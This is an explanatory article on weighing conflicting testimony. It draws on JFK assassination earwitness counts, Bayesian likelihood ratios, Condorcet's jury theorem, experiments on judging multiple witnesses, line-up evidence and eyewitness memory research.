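# Peer disagreement and the reliability of witnesses: when a few accurate reports outweigh many sincere but conflicting ones

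## What the question asks

Peer disagreement is disagreement between people who have equally good evidence on a question and are equally likely to judge it correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers as a group began to study it rigorously only in this century. Conflicting testimony is an older, similar problem. Several people see the same event and honestly describe what they believe happened, but their accounts conflict. Judges and historians have always had to decide how much weight to give each account. Someone who disagrees with an equally able colleague must make a similar decision about how much weight to give the colleague's opinion.

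### The witnesses in Dealey Plaza

The assassination of President John F. Kennedy in Dallas on 22 November 1963 left an unusually full record of honest people contradicting one another. In *The Shots from the Texas School Book Depository*, a chapter of the Warren Commission's 1964 report, the witnesses agree that there was gunfire as the President's car passed through Dealey Plaza, but disagree about how many shots there were and where they came from. Most heard three shots, some heard two or four, and a few heard perhaps five or six.

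Distance alone cannot explain why the reports differ, because five men who watched from the same railway bridge at the far end of the plaza gave five different accounts. Austin Miller heard three shots from around the President's car, and Frank Reilly heard three from some trees on the north side of the street. S. M. Holland heard four from the trees and saw a puff of smoke there. Royce Skelton also heard four but could not tell where they came from. Thomas Murphy heard two, from a spot just west of the Texas School Book Depository, the warehouse overlooking the route.

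People closer to the Depository gave more specific reports. Howard Brennan, a steamfitter sitting across the street, saw a man fire a rifle from a sixth-floor window and remembered two shots. Amos Euins, a fifteen-year-old, saw a man shoot from the same window and believed there were four. Harold Norman, who was directly below on the fifth floor, heard the rifle's bolt and the cartridge cases dropping on the floor above him. The Commission settled on three shots, chiefly because police had found three spent cartridges by that window, though it conceded that the gunman might have brought one of them already empty and fired only twice.

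Counting the witnesses is harder than it sounds. Green (1979), who analysed the earwitness reports for a congressional committee that reopened the case, compared two counts that grouped the witnesses by the place they named. Josiah Thompson made one for the book *Six Seconds in Dallas*, and the committee's staff made the other. Nearly everyone in the staff's count also appears in Thompson's. The "knoll" is a grassy slope beside the road, ahead of the President's car.

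| Origin of the shots | Thompson | Committee staff |
|---|---|---|
| Depository | 25 | 49 |
| Knoll | 33 | 21 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 30 |
| Don't know | 126 | 78 |
| Total | 190 | 178 |

The knoll leads in Thompson's count, but the Depository leads by more than two to one in the staff's. Green attributed most of the discrepancy to how they classified witnesses. Thompson listed Abraham Zapruder, whose home movie recorded the killing, as a knoll witness, while the staff listed him as undecided because he had testified that he formed no opinion about where the shots came from. Witnesses agreed far more on the number of shots, with 132 of the staff's 178 reporting three.

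### Sincerity, accuracy and reliability

None of these people need have lied. Green's account of the acoustics explains how a sincere listener could be wrong about both where the shots came from and how many there were. A rifle bullet travels faster than sound, so a bystander hears both the blast from the muzzle and a shock wave that spreads from the bullet in flight. The shock wave seems to come from somewhere along the bullet's path. In a test at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, an army range, experimenters muffled the muzzle blast and asked 20 to 30 observers to point to the source. About three quarters pointed at the bullet's path and a quarter pointed in the opposite direction, so neither group pointed at the gun. In Dealey Plaza, strong echoes also followed each shot by half a second to a second and a half, and a startled listener could easily have counted an echo as another shot.

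Accuracy is the share of a witness's statements that are true, and the same witness can be right about some things and wrong about others. If the Commission was right, Brennan and Euins were both correct about the window and both wrong about the number of shots. Errors can also occur when someone else relays what a witness said. Euins correctly told a police sergeant that the shots came from the floor "under the ledge", which was the sixth, but the sergeant counted the floors in a hurry and radioed headquarters that a witness had named the fifth.

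Reliability is harder to observe, because it depends on what a witness would have reported had things been otherwise. It is how strongly the witness's reports depend on the truth. Measuring it requires knowing how often the witness would report something if it were true and how often they would report it if it were false. Waubert de Puiseau, Aßfalg and colleagues, in *Extracting the Truth From Conflicting Eyewitness Reports* (2012), take these two measures from memory research, where psychologists call them hit and false alarm rates.

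Accuracy is not an adequate substitute. Suppose nine of every ten shots in a test come from the Depository, and one listener answers "Depository" every time without paying attention. That listener is right 90 per cent of the time, but would have given the same answer had the shot come from the knoll, so nobody can learn from the answer where the shot came from.

Only one of the two numbers is easy to measure. To check Norman's story, the Commission's staff put him back at his window while a Secret Service agent worked a rifle bolt overhead and dropped three cartridge cases on the floor. Norman heard them, and in later repetitions so did all seven commissioners. The experiment showed that a man in that position would probably hear falling cartridges if there were any. It could not measure how often such a man, excited and talking with two friends, would believe he had heard them when there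 were none.

### One witness, one yes-or-no question

Green's study contains both numbers, at least for expert listeners. In August 1978 marksmen fired test shots in Dealey Plaza from the Depository and from the knoll. Two hearing specialists, Dennis McFadden and Frederick Wightman, listened without knowing the order and guessed where each shot came from. McFadden identified the origin of 53 of 57 shots correctly, and Wightman 47. Their average accuracy was almost the same for both sites, and the calculation below assumes that each man was also equally accurate for both.

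If a test shot came from the Depository, the probability that McFadden would report "Depository" is 53/57, or about 93 per cent. If it came from the knoll, the probability that he would make the same report by mistake is 4/57, or about 7 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 53/4, or about 13.

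The likelihood ratio does not by itself give the probability that the shot came from the Depository. That depends also on the prior odds, meaning the odds on the claim before the report comes in. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the odds afterwards, called the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the organisers chose the site by tossing a coin, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are about 13 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. If they fired only one shot in ten from the Depository, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same report from the same listener gives posterior odds of about 1.5 to 1, a probability of only 60 per cent.

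Of 1,000 shots under that arrangement, 100 come from the Depository, and McFadden correctly identifies 93 of them. The other 900 come from the knoll, and he mistakes 63 of those for Depository shots. He therefore reports "Depository" 156 times and is right in 60 per cent of those reports. With Wightman as the listener, the likelihood ratio is 47/10, or 4.7, and the same report would make the probability of the Depository about 34 per cent, so the knoll would still be more likely.

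These ratios should not be applied to the crowd of 1963, because the two specialists were expecting gunfire and knew there were only two possible sites. Green also thought the emotion of the real event might have greatly affected people's judgement of direction, but saw no way to quantify the effect.

Prior odds matter outside experiments too. The Warren Commission discounted the people who heard shots from the knoll because it had found no credible evidence of a gunman there. The House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Scientific Acoustical Evidence Establishes a High Probability That Two Gunmen Fired* (1979) deals with the same testimony. The original statements had not changed, but by then the committee had an acoustic analysis of a police recording that pointed to a second gunman on the knoll, so it regarded the knoll witnesses "in a different light". A panel of the National Academy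 of Sciences rejected the acoustic analysis in 1982.

### Three questions that are easily confused

Most sets of conflicting reports have a core claim, which is a statement found in all or most of the reports. In Dallas, the core claim was that someone fired on the motorcade. A detail is a further statement on which the reports may conflict, such as the number of shots. Details can be important. The number of shots mattered a good deal to the investigators because one man with a bolt-action rifle could fire only so many in the few seconds available.

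Many people near the Depository thought the shots had come from the railway bridge or from the ground west of the building. Only a handful saw a rifle in the window or heard one overhead. The Commission sided with the handful, but it also had the cartridges, the rifle and the bullet fragments, so its verdict does not show how much weight the reports would have deserved alone. In general, whether a few reports can outweigh many depends on how many extra witnesses it takes to offset a given difference in reliability, which is a problem in probability theory.

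Does conflict over details discredit the core claim? Brennan reported two shots and Euins reported four, so they cannot both be right. A lawyer might argue that a witness who is wrong about the number of shots deserves less trust about the window, or even that such contradictions cast doubt on the whole story. This problem would remain even if all the witnesses were equally reliable, so it is separate from whether a few can outweigh many. Green checked whether the number of shots a witness reported was related to where the witness thought they came from. Of the 171 witnesses in that comparison, 20 named the knoll. If the two answers were unrelated, about 15 of those 20 should have reported three shots, and 11 did. Across all the combinations of answers, Green saw no reason to suspect a connection. This finding covers only one crowd and two details, and it leaves open how much a mistake about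 a detail should count against the core claim.

Even if one good witness is worth ten bad ones, all eleven may seem equally good. In Dallas the investigators could sometimes check. James Altgens, a press photographer, was confident that he had taken a picture at almost the same moment as the first shot, but comparison with Zapruder's film put the picture about two seconds after the President was hit in the neck. Without a film, Altgens's account would have been hard to dispute. As Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues point out, investigators rarely know the true answers beforehand. Green concluded that the acoustics could have misled any of the earwitnesses and that none deserved more credence than another.

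People often treat these problems as one. Those who argue that the accurate minority should prevail usually assume that it can be identified. Someone who dismisses a whole story because the witnesses contradict one another assumes that errors about details make the rest of it unreliable. Either assumption may be correct in a given case, but each needs its own argument.

### Independence and epistemic peers

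Two reports are independent if hearing one would not change the probability of the other for someone who already knew the truth. Independent witnesses may well agree because they are responding to the same event, but they have no further link that would make them agree even when they are wrong.

The witnesses in Dealey Plaza had several such links. Robert Jackson, a newspaper photographer in the motorcade, shouted that there was a rifle in the window. Malcolm Couch, a cameraman in the same car, then looked up and saw about a foot of the barrel. Couch saw it himself, but only after hearing what to look for. Shared surroundings can have a similar effect on people who never speak to each other. Green found that witnesses near the knoll were more likely to name the knoll and witnesses near the Depository to name the Depository, so two people standing together could easily make the same mistake.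 Newspapers also spread the figure of three shots, which officials had decided on soon after the police found the cartridges, and the Warren Commission acknowledged that this publicity might have influenced what witnesses later recalled. The large majority for three shots may therefore contain fewer separate observations than its size suggests.

Two people are epistemic peers on a question when they have equally good evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. The 2018 encyclopedia article gives the example of two siblings who remember the family piano in different rooms. Both lived in the house, and they are about equally honest and equally good at remembering childhood. Peers need not match in every respect, because one person's better memory may make up for the other's closer attention. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, considers a stricter case,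 in which two people have exactly the same evidence and, as far as anyone can tell, equally good track records. Two attentive jurors who sat through the same trial would be an example.

Philosophers compare such disagreements with conflicting testimony because a peer's opinion seems to be evidence, as a witness's report is. According to the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning that a reliable inquirer believes something is a reason to believe it, even for a listener who already holds another view. Kelly, who goes on to reject the conclusion that peers must always meet halfway, illustrates the comparison with two people who consult equally reliable thermometers. One reads 68 degrees and the other 72, and it would be unreasonable for either person to trust a reading just because it came from their own instrument. Jurors differ from thermometers in at least one way,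 because each thermometer takes its own measurement of the air, while the jurors have all heard the same evidence.

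## How much weight one report carries

Suppose McFadden and Wightman, the two hearing specialists in Dealey Plaza, both report that a test shot came from the Depository. We can apply Bayes' rule to one report at a time. McFadden's report multiplies the prior odds by 13.25, and Wightman's then multiplies the updated odds by 4.7.

The second step works only if the two men are independent. McFadden has already answered, so what matters is how probable Wightman's answer is, given McFadden's, if the shot came from the Depository, and how probable it is, given McFadden's, if the shot came from the knoll. If they are independent, McFadden's answer drops out of both probabilities, and Wightman's likelihood ratio (LR) is still 4.7. The same reasoning applies to a third witness and a fourth, so for any number of independent reports:

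posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × …

Together the two reports multiply the odds that a shot came from the Depository by about 62. When only one shot in ten comes from there, adding Wightman's report to McFadden's raises the probability from 60 per cent to 87. If Wightman reports the knoll instead, his report divides the odds by 4.7. The two reports together then multiply the odds by 2.8, which still favours the Depository but is just over a fifth of the ratio for McFadden's report alone. These figures assume that no freak echo misled both men on the same shot.

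Multiplying likelihood ratios makes it hard to see how many poor witnesses equal a good one. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so the weight of a report is defined as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In base 10, a weight of 1 multiplies the odds by ten, a weight of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a negative weight lowers them. McFadden's report has a weight of 1.12 and Wightman's has a weight of 0.67.

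If a witness to a yes-or-no question is right with probability p whichever answer is true, their report has a likelihood ratio of p/(1−p). The table gives the weights for several levels of accuracy. Its last column shows how many opposing witnesses, each right 60 per cent of the time and all giving the same answer, it would take to outweigh one witness at each level.

| Witness is right | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Opponents needed |
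|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.37 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.95 | 6 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.28 | 8 |
| 99% | 99 | 2.00 | 12 |

A witness who is right 95 per cent of the time therefore outweighs seven of these opponents but not eight. If the two answers were equally probable beforehand, the witness's answer has a 53 per cent chance of being right against seven opponents and a 43 per cent chance against eight.

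The result depends heavily on how accurate the opposing witnesses are. Four who are right 70 per cent of the time are enough to outweigh the same witness, but it takes 74 if they are right only 51 per cent of the time. Small mistakes in estimating the accuracy of mediocre witnesses can therefore reverse the verdict, and accuracy is hard to estimate. A witness who is right less than half the time on a yes-or-no question has a negative weight, so that witness's "yes" is evidence for "no".

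### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) sets out the French mathematician Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which covers the case in which everyone is equally reliable. An odd number of people, N, vote independently between two answers that are equally probable beforehand, and each votes correctly with probability p. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with N and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, that probability falls towards zero as N grows. If p is exactly one half, the size of the group makes no difference.

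To find the probability that the majority is right, one adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(N,h) pʰ(1−p)ᴺ⁻ʰ, for h from (N+1)/2 to N

If three voters judge independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three will be right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two will be right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With eleven such voters the majority is right 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 about 98 per cent. Far fewer voters are needed when each is more accurate. With thirteen who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

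The theorem concerns how well a group can expect to do before anyone votes. Once the votes are in, the multiplication rule implies that only the margin matters. Each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by p/(1−p) and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel in pairs. A 52 to 49 split is therefore as strong evidence as a unanimous vote of three. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, both results make the majority's answer about 77 per cent probable.

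Grofman and colleagues also give a formula for trading numbers against ability. By majority vote, it puts three people who are each right 80 per cent of the time about level with forty who are each right 60 per cent of the time, with both groups right about nine times in ten. That is more than thirteen weaker people for each stronger one, compared with only four in the table above. The table's figure is lower because it assumes that the four agree. Four people who are each right 60 per cent of the time will all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question only about 16 per cent of the time, and otherwise some of their votes cancel. Someone choosing a panel should therefore prefer a few good judges to many mediocre ones by a wider margin than the weights alone suggest. But if the mediocre judges have already spoken and happen to agree, their agreement should count at full weight.

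Grofman and colleagues report a generalisation of Condorcet's theorem in which voters can differ in ability, and a large group still does well if their average accuracy exceeds one half. This does not always hold for small groups. If one person is always right and two others are each right 28 per cent of the time, their average accuracy is 52 per cent, but the majority is right only 48 per cent of the time, because the two poor judges can outvote the one who is always right.

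### Unequal votes

It would be better in that case to give the infallible person more votes. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) looked for the best way to combine the opinions of people who share a goal but differ in how well they judge how to reach it, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. The best rule gives each person a vote in proportion to log(p/(1−p)), the weight in the table above, and chooses the side with the larger total.

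This follows from the multiplication rule. If the two answers are equally probable beforehand, the odds on "yes" are the product of the ratios of everyone who said "yes", divided by the product of the ratios of everyone who said "no". These odds are better than even exactly when the "yes" weights add up to more than the "no" weights. No other rule can be right more often, since this one always picks the more probable answer.

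In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) consider a group of five, two of whom are each right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. If one of the best two decides alone, the group is right 90 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote lowers this to 87.7 per cent, because the three weaker members can outvote the two stronger ones. Weighting the votes optimally raises it to 92.7 per cent. Under these weights, the two best members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they do not. The weaker members therefore improve the group's judgement, provided that they cannot overrule the stronger two when those two agree.

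Sometimes weaker members should have no influence. Suppose that three people are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time. Their reports have weights of 0.09, 0.18 and 0.37. The first two weights add up to less than the third, so the third person should decide alone. A majority vote would be right about 67 per cent of the time, less often than the third person. But if the first person improves from 55 to 65 per cent, the two weaker members together outweigh the third, and a simple majority vote becomes the best rule, right about 72 per cent of the time.

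Each person's weight depends only on that person's own accuracy and is the same in every group. Changing one person's ability seems to change what everyone's vote is worth, but Shapley and Grofman point out that this is an illusion. Who else is voting affects only whether a person's weight can ever tip the balance. A witness's report therefore has the same weight whether it is the first or the fiftieth, as long as the witnesses are independent.

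### When the many disagree among themselves

When a question has more than two possible answers, as many do, a crowd of poor witnesses can scatter their errors across several wrong ones. The result depends heavily on how much they scatter.

One of five suspects, A to E, committed a crime, and each is equally likely to be guilty before any witness reports. Two good witnesses, who are right 80 per cent of the time, both name A. Ten poor witnesses are right 30 per cent of the time. A mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the four innocent suspects, so a good witness names each of them 5 per cent of the time and a poor witness 17.5 per cent. Even the poor witnesses provide some evidence, because guessing among five suspects would succeed only 20 per cent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, being right 30 per cent of the time would be worse than guessing.

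A good witness who names a suspect multiplies the odds of that suspect against each of the others by 80/5, or 16. A poor witness multiplies them by 30/17.5, or about 1.7. Suppose two good witnesses name A, while the ten poor witnesses split, with four naming B, two C, two D, one A and one E. B leads the count by four votes to A's three. But A's score is 16 × 16 × (30/17.5), or about 439, and B's is (30/17.5)⁴, or about 8.6. The scores of C, D and E add up to less than B's. Dividing each score by the total gives A a probability of 96 per cent and B less than 2 per cent.

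Now suppose that all ten poor witnesses name B. B's score rises to about 219, A's falls to 256, and A's probability drops to 54 per cent. One more poor witness for B would make B the more probable culprit. Both versions have the same numbers of good and poor witnesses, with the same reliability. But in the first, most of the poor witnesses contradict one another, and each of their reports counts against the suspects that the others named.

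Even if B were guilty, ten witnesses this poor would all name B only about six times in a million. Anyone who met such a case in practice should suspect that the witnesses were better than they seemed or that they were not independent. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of several doctors who agree on a diagnosis but all took the same poor medical course.

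The even spread of errors matters too. Suppose B looks so much like A that poor witnesses name B 30 per cent of the time whichever of the two they saw. Ten reports of B from them are then no evidence for B over A. If the good witnesses can still tell the two apart as well as before, A's probability is above 99 per cent despite those ten reports. An investigator therefore needs to know which mistakes witnesses tend to make as well as how often they make them.

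### The missing petty cash

People do not find this kind of reasoning easy, even in very simple cases. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, asked 60 Americans to imagine managing a business from which petty cash had gone missing. Five employees might report that someone had stolen it. When a theft has happened, one of them reports it 95 per cent of the time, and the other four do so only 15 per cent of the time. All five have a 10 per cent probability of reporting a theft that did not happen.

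Chris's report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/10, or 9.5, and each of the others has a ratio of 15/10, or 1.5. Four of the weaker reports together have a ratio of 1.5⁴, or about 5.06, so Chris's report alone is stronger evidence than all four, and it would take six such reports to outweigh it. Chris's report combined with Alan's has a ratio of 14.25.

The participants ranked five combinations of reports from most to least convincing, and only five people got the whole order right. Eight put Chris and Alan together in first place, while 29 chose the four weak witnesses and 22 chose Chris alone. The paper describes those eight as the only people who ranked the pair above Chris, but by its own figures 19 people ranked Chris last, so they must have ranked the pair higher. Those 19 seem to have judged by the number of witnesses, and many others seem to have looked only for the best witness.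 Their average confidence rating was 82 per cent.

Another paper, *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses* (Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch, 2023), reports a second experiment in which 60 people were given the same story and asked for probabilities instead of a ranking. They were asked to start from a 50 per cent probability of theft.

| Who reports a theft | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Median estimate |
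|---|---|---|---|
| Chris, Alan and Edward | 21.4 | 95.5% | 89% |
| Chris and Alan | 14.25 | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Chris | 9.5 | 90.5% | 90% |
| Alan, Brad, David and Edward | 5.06 | 83.5% | 65.5% |
| Brad and David | 2.25 | 69.2% | 60% |
| Edward | 1.5 | 60% | 58.5% |

The typical estimate was close to correct for single witnesses but always too low for groups, and the largest error was for the four weak witnesses. An estimate of 65.5 per cent implies a ratio of about 1.9, which is less than two of these witnesses would justify. Participants evidently gave a weak report some weight, but barely raised their estimates as such reports accumulated.

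Participants also tended to find Chris's story less believable once Alan had confirmed it. Of the 60 participants, 34 did not raise their estimate when Alan's report was added to Chris's, and the estimates for the pair were significantly lower than for Chris alone. Failing to raise the estimate is a mistake as long as Alan is even slightly more likely to report a real theft than an imaginary one. Phillips and colleagues suggest that some people may average the reports, so that adding a weak report to a strong one lowers their estimate. They also say that adding Edward's report lowered the estimates further, but this is less convincing because the median rose from 86.5 to 89 per cent.

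A third experiment casts doubt on how general this effect is. In a further paper, *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2025) presented the reports one at a time and asked at each step whether theft was now more likely, less likely or just as likely as before. No more than 10 per cent of participants at any step answered "less likely", and the median estimate rose only from 89.5 per cent for Chris alone to 90 per cent for Chris and Alan. The earlier drop may therefore have occurred because participants saw all the combinations side by side. But between 37 and 45 per cent of participants at each step thought that another report made no difference, and only 19 of the 60 gave the right answer every time. Those who recognised that theft had become more likely usually gave estimates close to the correct ones.

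Across the three studies, people given a mixture of good and poor witnesses often ignored either the witnesses' quality or their number. The experiments were small and the witnesses were hypothetical. A hit rate of 15 per cent may also have sounded so low that some participants missed that it was higher than the rate of false reports. The task would be harder with real witnesses, because their accuracy rates are not given.

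### When a good witness says nothing

In the petty-cash story, employees either report a theft or stay silent. The experiments covered only reports, but we can use the same numbers to calculate how much weight silence carries. Chris stays silent 5 per cent of the time if there was a theft and 90 per cent of the time if there was none. The likelihood ratio of Chris's silence is therefore 5/90, or about 0.056, which makes it stronger evidence against theft than Chris's report would have been for it.

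Suppose the four weak witnesses all report a theft and Chris, who would have known about one, does not. The combined ratio is 5.06 × 0.056, or 0.28, so starting from even odds, the probability of theft is 22 per cent. A manager who considered only the statements on file would see four reports of theft and no denials, and would put the probability at 84 per cent.

Silence from the weak witnesses matters much less. Each stays silent 85 per cent of the time when there is a theft and 90 per cent of the time when there is not, a ratio of 0.94. If Chris reports a theft and the other four say nothing, the combined ratio falls only from 9.5 to about 7.6, and theft is still 88 per cent probable.

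An argument from silence works only if there is good reason to think the witness was in a position to speak. If there is an even chance that Chris was on holiday and knew nothing about the cash, silence after a theft becomes much less surprising. Its ratio rises from 0.056 to about 0.55, which, combined with the four weak reports, makes the probability of theft 74 per cent. The manager could learn more by checking the holiday calendar than by finding another weak witness.

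### Line-ups in which only some witnesses pick the suspect

Police line-ups often produce a similar mixture of reports and non-reports. The police show a witness one suspect among several "fillers", people they know to be innocent, and the witness may pick the suspect, pick a filler or pick nobody. *Blackstone and the Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence* (Clark, 2011) gives example figures for how often each outcome occurs when the suspect is guilty and when the suspect is innocent.

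| Witness picks | Suspect guilty | Suspect innocent | Likelihood ratio for guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| A filler | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Nobody | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |

If the odds of guilt start even, one identification raises the probability that the suspect is guilty to 83 per cent, and two independent ones raise it to 96 per cent. If one witness picks the suspect and a second picks nobody, the combined ratio is 5 × 0.6, or 3, and the probability of guilt is 75 per cent. If the second picks a filler, the probability is 71 per cent. After one identification and three witnesses who pick nobody, the ratio is 1.08, so the odds are almost even again. A fourth such witness would make innocence more probable than guilt.

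Witnesses who do not pick the suspect are easy to overlook. Clark explains that the police take identifications of a suspect to the prosecutor, while picking a filler almost never leads to a prosecution, because everyone knows it is a mistake. A filler pick is still evidence about the suspect, since a witness who remembered the culprit's face should have been drawn to the suspect if the suspect was the culprit. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* cites a field study of 1,039 real line-ups in which about 40 per cent of all identifications were of fillers. A jury that hears only from the witness who picked the suspect may therefore give the identification more weight than all the responses together would justify.

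These ratios depend on how readily a witness picks anyone. Clark describes a witness as comparing the suspect with a memory of the culprit and saying yes when the match is close enough. A cautious witness demands a closer match, and so makes fewer false identifications but misses more guilty suspects. If two witnesses have equally good memories, the more cautious one's identification usually carries more weight, and that witness's failure to identify anyone carries less.

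The weight of an identification also depends on the suspect's prior probability of guilt. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* contrasts a police precinct where suspects are almost never guilty with one where they almost always are. In the first precinct, even a confident identification deserves scepticism. With Clark's figures, if one suspect in ten is guilty, a single identification raises the probability of guilt to only 36 per cent.

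### Whether courts should count witnesses

Deuteronomy requires two or three witnesses to establish a charge. Article III of the United States Constitution keeps a version of this rule for treason, which requires two witnesses to the same overt act unless the accused confesses in open court. Ordinary criminal trials don't follow this rule. Under California's standard jury instructions, for example, one witness can be enough to prove a fact, and jurors should not simply side with the larger number when witnesses conflict.

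A rule requiring two witnesses is crude because it ignores how much weight each report carries. Two witnesses who are each right 60 per cent of the time satisfy it with a combined likelihood ratio of only 2.25, while one who is right 95 per cent of the time fails it with a ratio of 19. But a court can count witnesses much more easily than it can measure their reliability. With Clark's line-up figures and even prior odds, a second identification also reduces the probability that the suspect is innocent from 17 per cent to 4 per cent. A society that greatly feared false convictions and had few other ways of checking testimony could reasonably have insisted on a second witness.

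The Californian instruction is closer to the mathematics because it lets jurors believe one good witness over several poor ones. The number of witnesses still matters under this instruction. A juror who relied only on the most impressive witness would be making the same mistake as the participants who thought that Alan's report added nothing to Chris's.

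## Why sincere witnesses make mistakes

Unlike the employees in the petty-cash story, real witnesses do not have known error rates, so it helps to understand what causes their errors. A witness has to see the event, attend to the part that later matters, retain the memory for weeks or months, recall it when asked, and describe it to someone who may already have a theory. An honest person can make a mistake at each of these steps, usually without noticing.

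### Seeing, attending and storing

A poor view limits what reaches memory. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reanalysed an experiment by Ayala and colleagues in which 6,230 people saw a culprit from one of five simulated distances and then looked for that person in a photo line-up. The share who picked the suspect with high confidence fell from 33 per cent at 10 feet to less than 3 per cent at 210 feet. Poor light, a brief view and severe stress also weaken memory for a face, according to Wixted and Wells (2017) in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, and people are worse at identifying someone of another race.

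Even with a good view, a witness may be looking at the wrong thing. People remember a culprit's face less well if the culprit had a weapon, which psychologists call weapon focus. Most experiments make it easy to pay attention by removing distractions. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, instead gave 1,055 children and adults virtual-reality headsets that let them look around while two culprits committed a minor theft. Memory for the culprits was weak in every age group, even among people who had 34 seconds to see them instead of six.

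Memories then fade, and some parts last longer than others. On one theory that Wixted and Wells discuss, a witness stores the look of a particular face and, separately, a general description, such as a young white man with short dark hair and a scruffy beard. A witness who has forgotten the face may still remember the description, and anyone who fits it can then seem familiar.

### The stop sign and the yield sign

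Information that a witness receives after the event can also enter their account. *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) is the classic demonstration. Students watched slides of a red Datsun that turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was waiting at the stop sign or, in the other version, the yield sign. For some students, this question named the wrong sign.

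After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the students looked at pairs of slides and chose the one they had seen before. Of those whose question had mentioned the right sign, 75 per cent chose correctly, compared with 41 per cent of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. The question seemed to be about a passing car, so the students had little reason to be wary of what it said about the sign.

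McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, pointed out that the result need not mean, as many people thought, that the false detail had overwritten the true one. Students who had never noticed the sign, or had forgotten it, might have relied on the question. The percentages fit this explanation, without any change in memory, if 16 per cent of the students remembered the sign and 70 per cent of the rest chose the one named in the question. When McCloskey and Zaragoza gave people a choice between the true object and one that nobody had mentioned, those who had been misled about the object chose the true one almost as often as those who had not.

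The effect is not guaranteed. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), in *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence*, showed 96 students slides of a similar accident and asked half of them a misleading question, but described the outcome as inconclusive. Still, later researchers have persuaded people of much larger falsehoods, including that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. How the error arises matters in practice, because if a suggestion has only obscured a true memory, a neutral question might still recover it. Without such a question, the witness will sincerely report what the questioner suggested.

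### Finding the memory again

In a line-up, an innocent person can be the best match for a witness's memory. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by another man who looked strikingly like him. The police suspected McAlister because of a sketch the victim had helped make, so he was likely to resemble her memory whether or not he was guilty. Wixted and Wells recommend that in such cases the other people in the line-up should resemble the sketch too.

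Colloff and colleagues measured how much harm an unfair line-up can do. They showed people a video of a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When the suspect was the only person in the line-up with that feature, about 66 per cent of the most confident identifications of the suspect were correct. The figure was about 86 per cent when everyone had the feature or the experimenters had covered that area on everyone.

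An officer who knows which person is the suspect can influence a witness without meaning to. Garrioch and Brimacombe had volunteers run line-ups that did not include the culprit, but told some of the volunteers that the culprit was standing in a particular position. Witnesses who picked the person their volunteer had in mind were much more confident than witnesses whose volunteer had no expectation, even though the volunteers had a script and had been told to follow it.

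Witnesses also make mistakes when they are pressed for an answer. Evans and Fisher showed people a short video of a crime, and those who were allowed to say "I don't know" gave answers that were 91 per cent correct. Accuracy fell to 79 per cent among those who had to answer every question, because they included guesses they would otherwise have withheld.

### What the DNA exonerations can show

The case against relying on eyewitnesses is based largely on convicted people whom DNA tests later cleared. Wixted and Wells count 349 such convictions in the United States between 1989 and 2016. Mistaken identification played a part in over 70 per cent of them, far more than any other cause. Kothari (2026) reports in *Five Facts About DNA Testing and Wrongful Convictions in 2026* that DNA testing has contributed to more than 600 exonerations. Few people doubt that most of the mistaken witnesses were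 sincere.

Seventy per cent of known wrongful convictions involved a mistaken witness, but this does not mean that witnesses are wrong 70 per cent of the time. An error rate is the share of all identifications that are mistaken, and calculating it requires counting the correct ones too, which never appear among exonerations. Suppose witnesses identify 10,000 defendants. If 100 of them are innocent, the error rate is 1 per cent, and if 1,000 are innocent, it is 10 per cent. Mistaken witnesses could account for 70 per cent of exonerations in both cases, as long as false confessions and the other causes of wrongful conviction were also ten times as common in the second.

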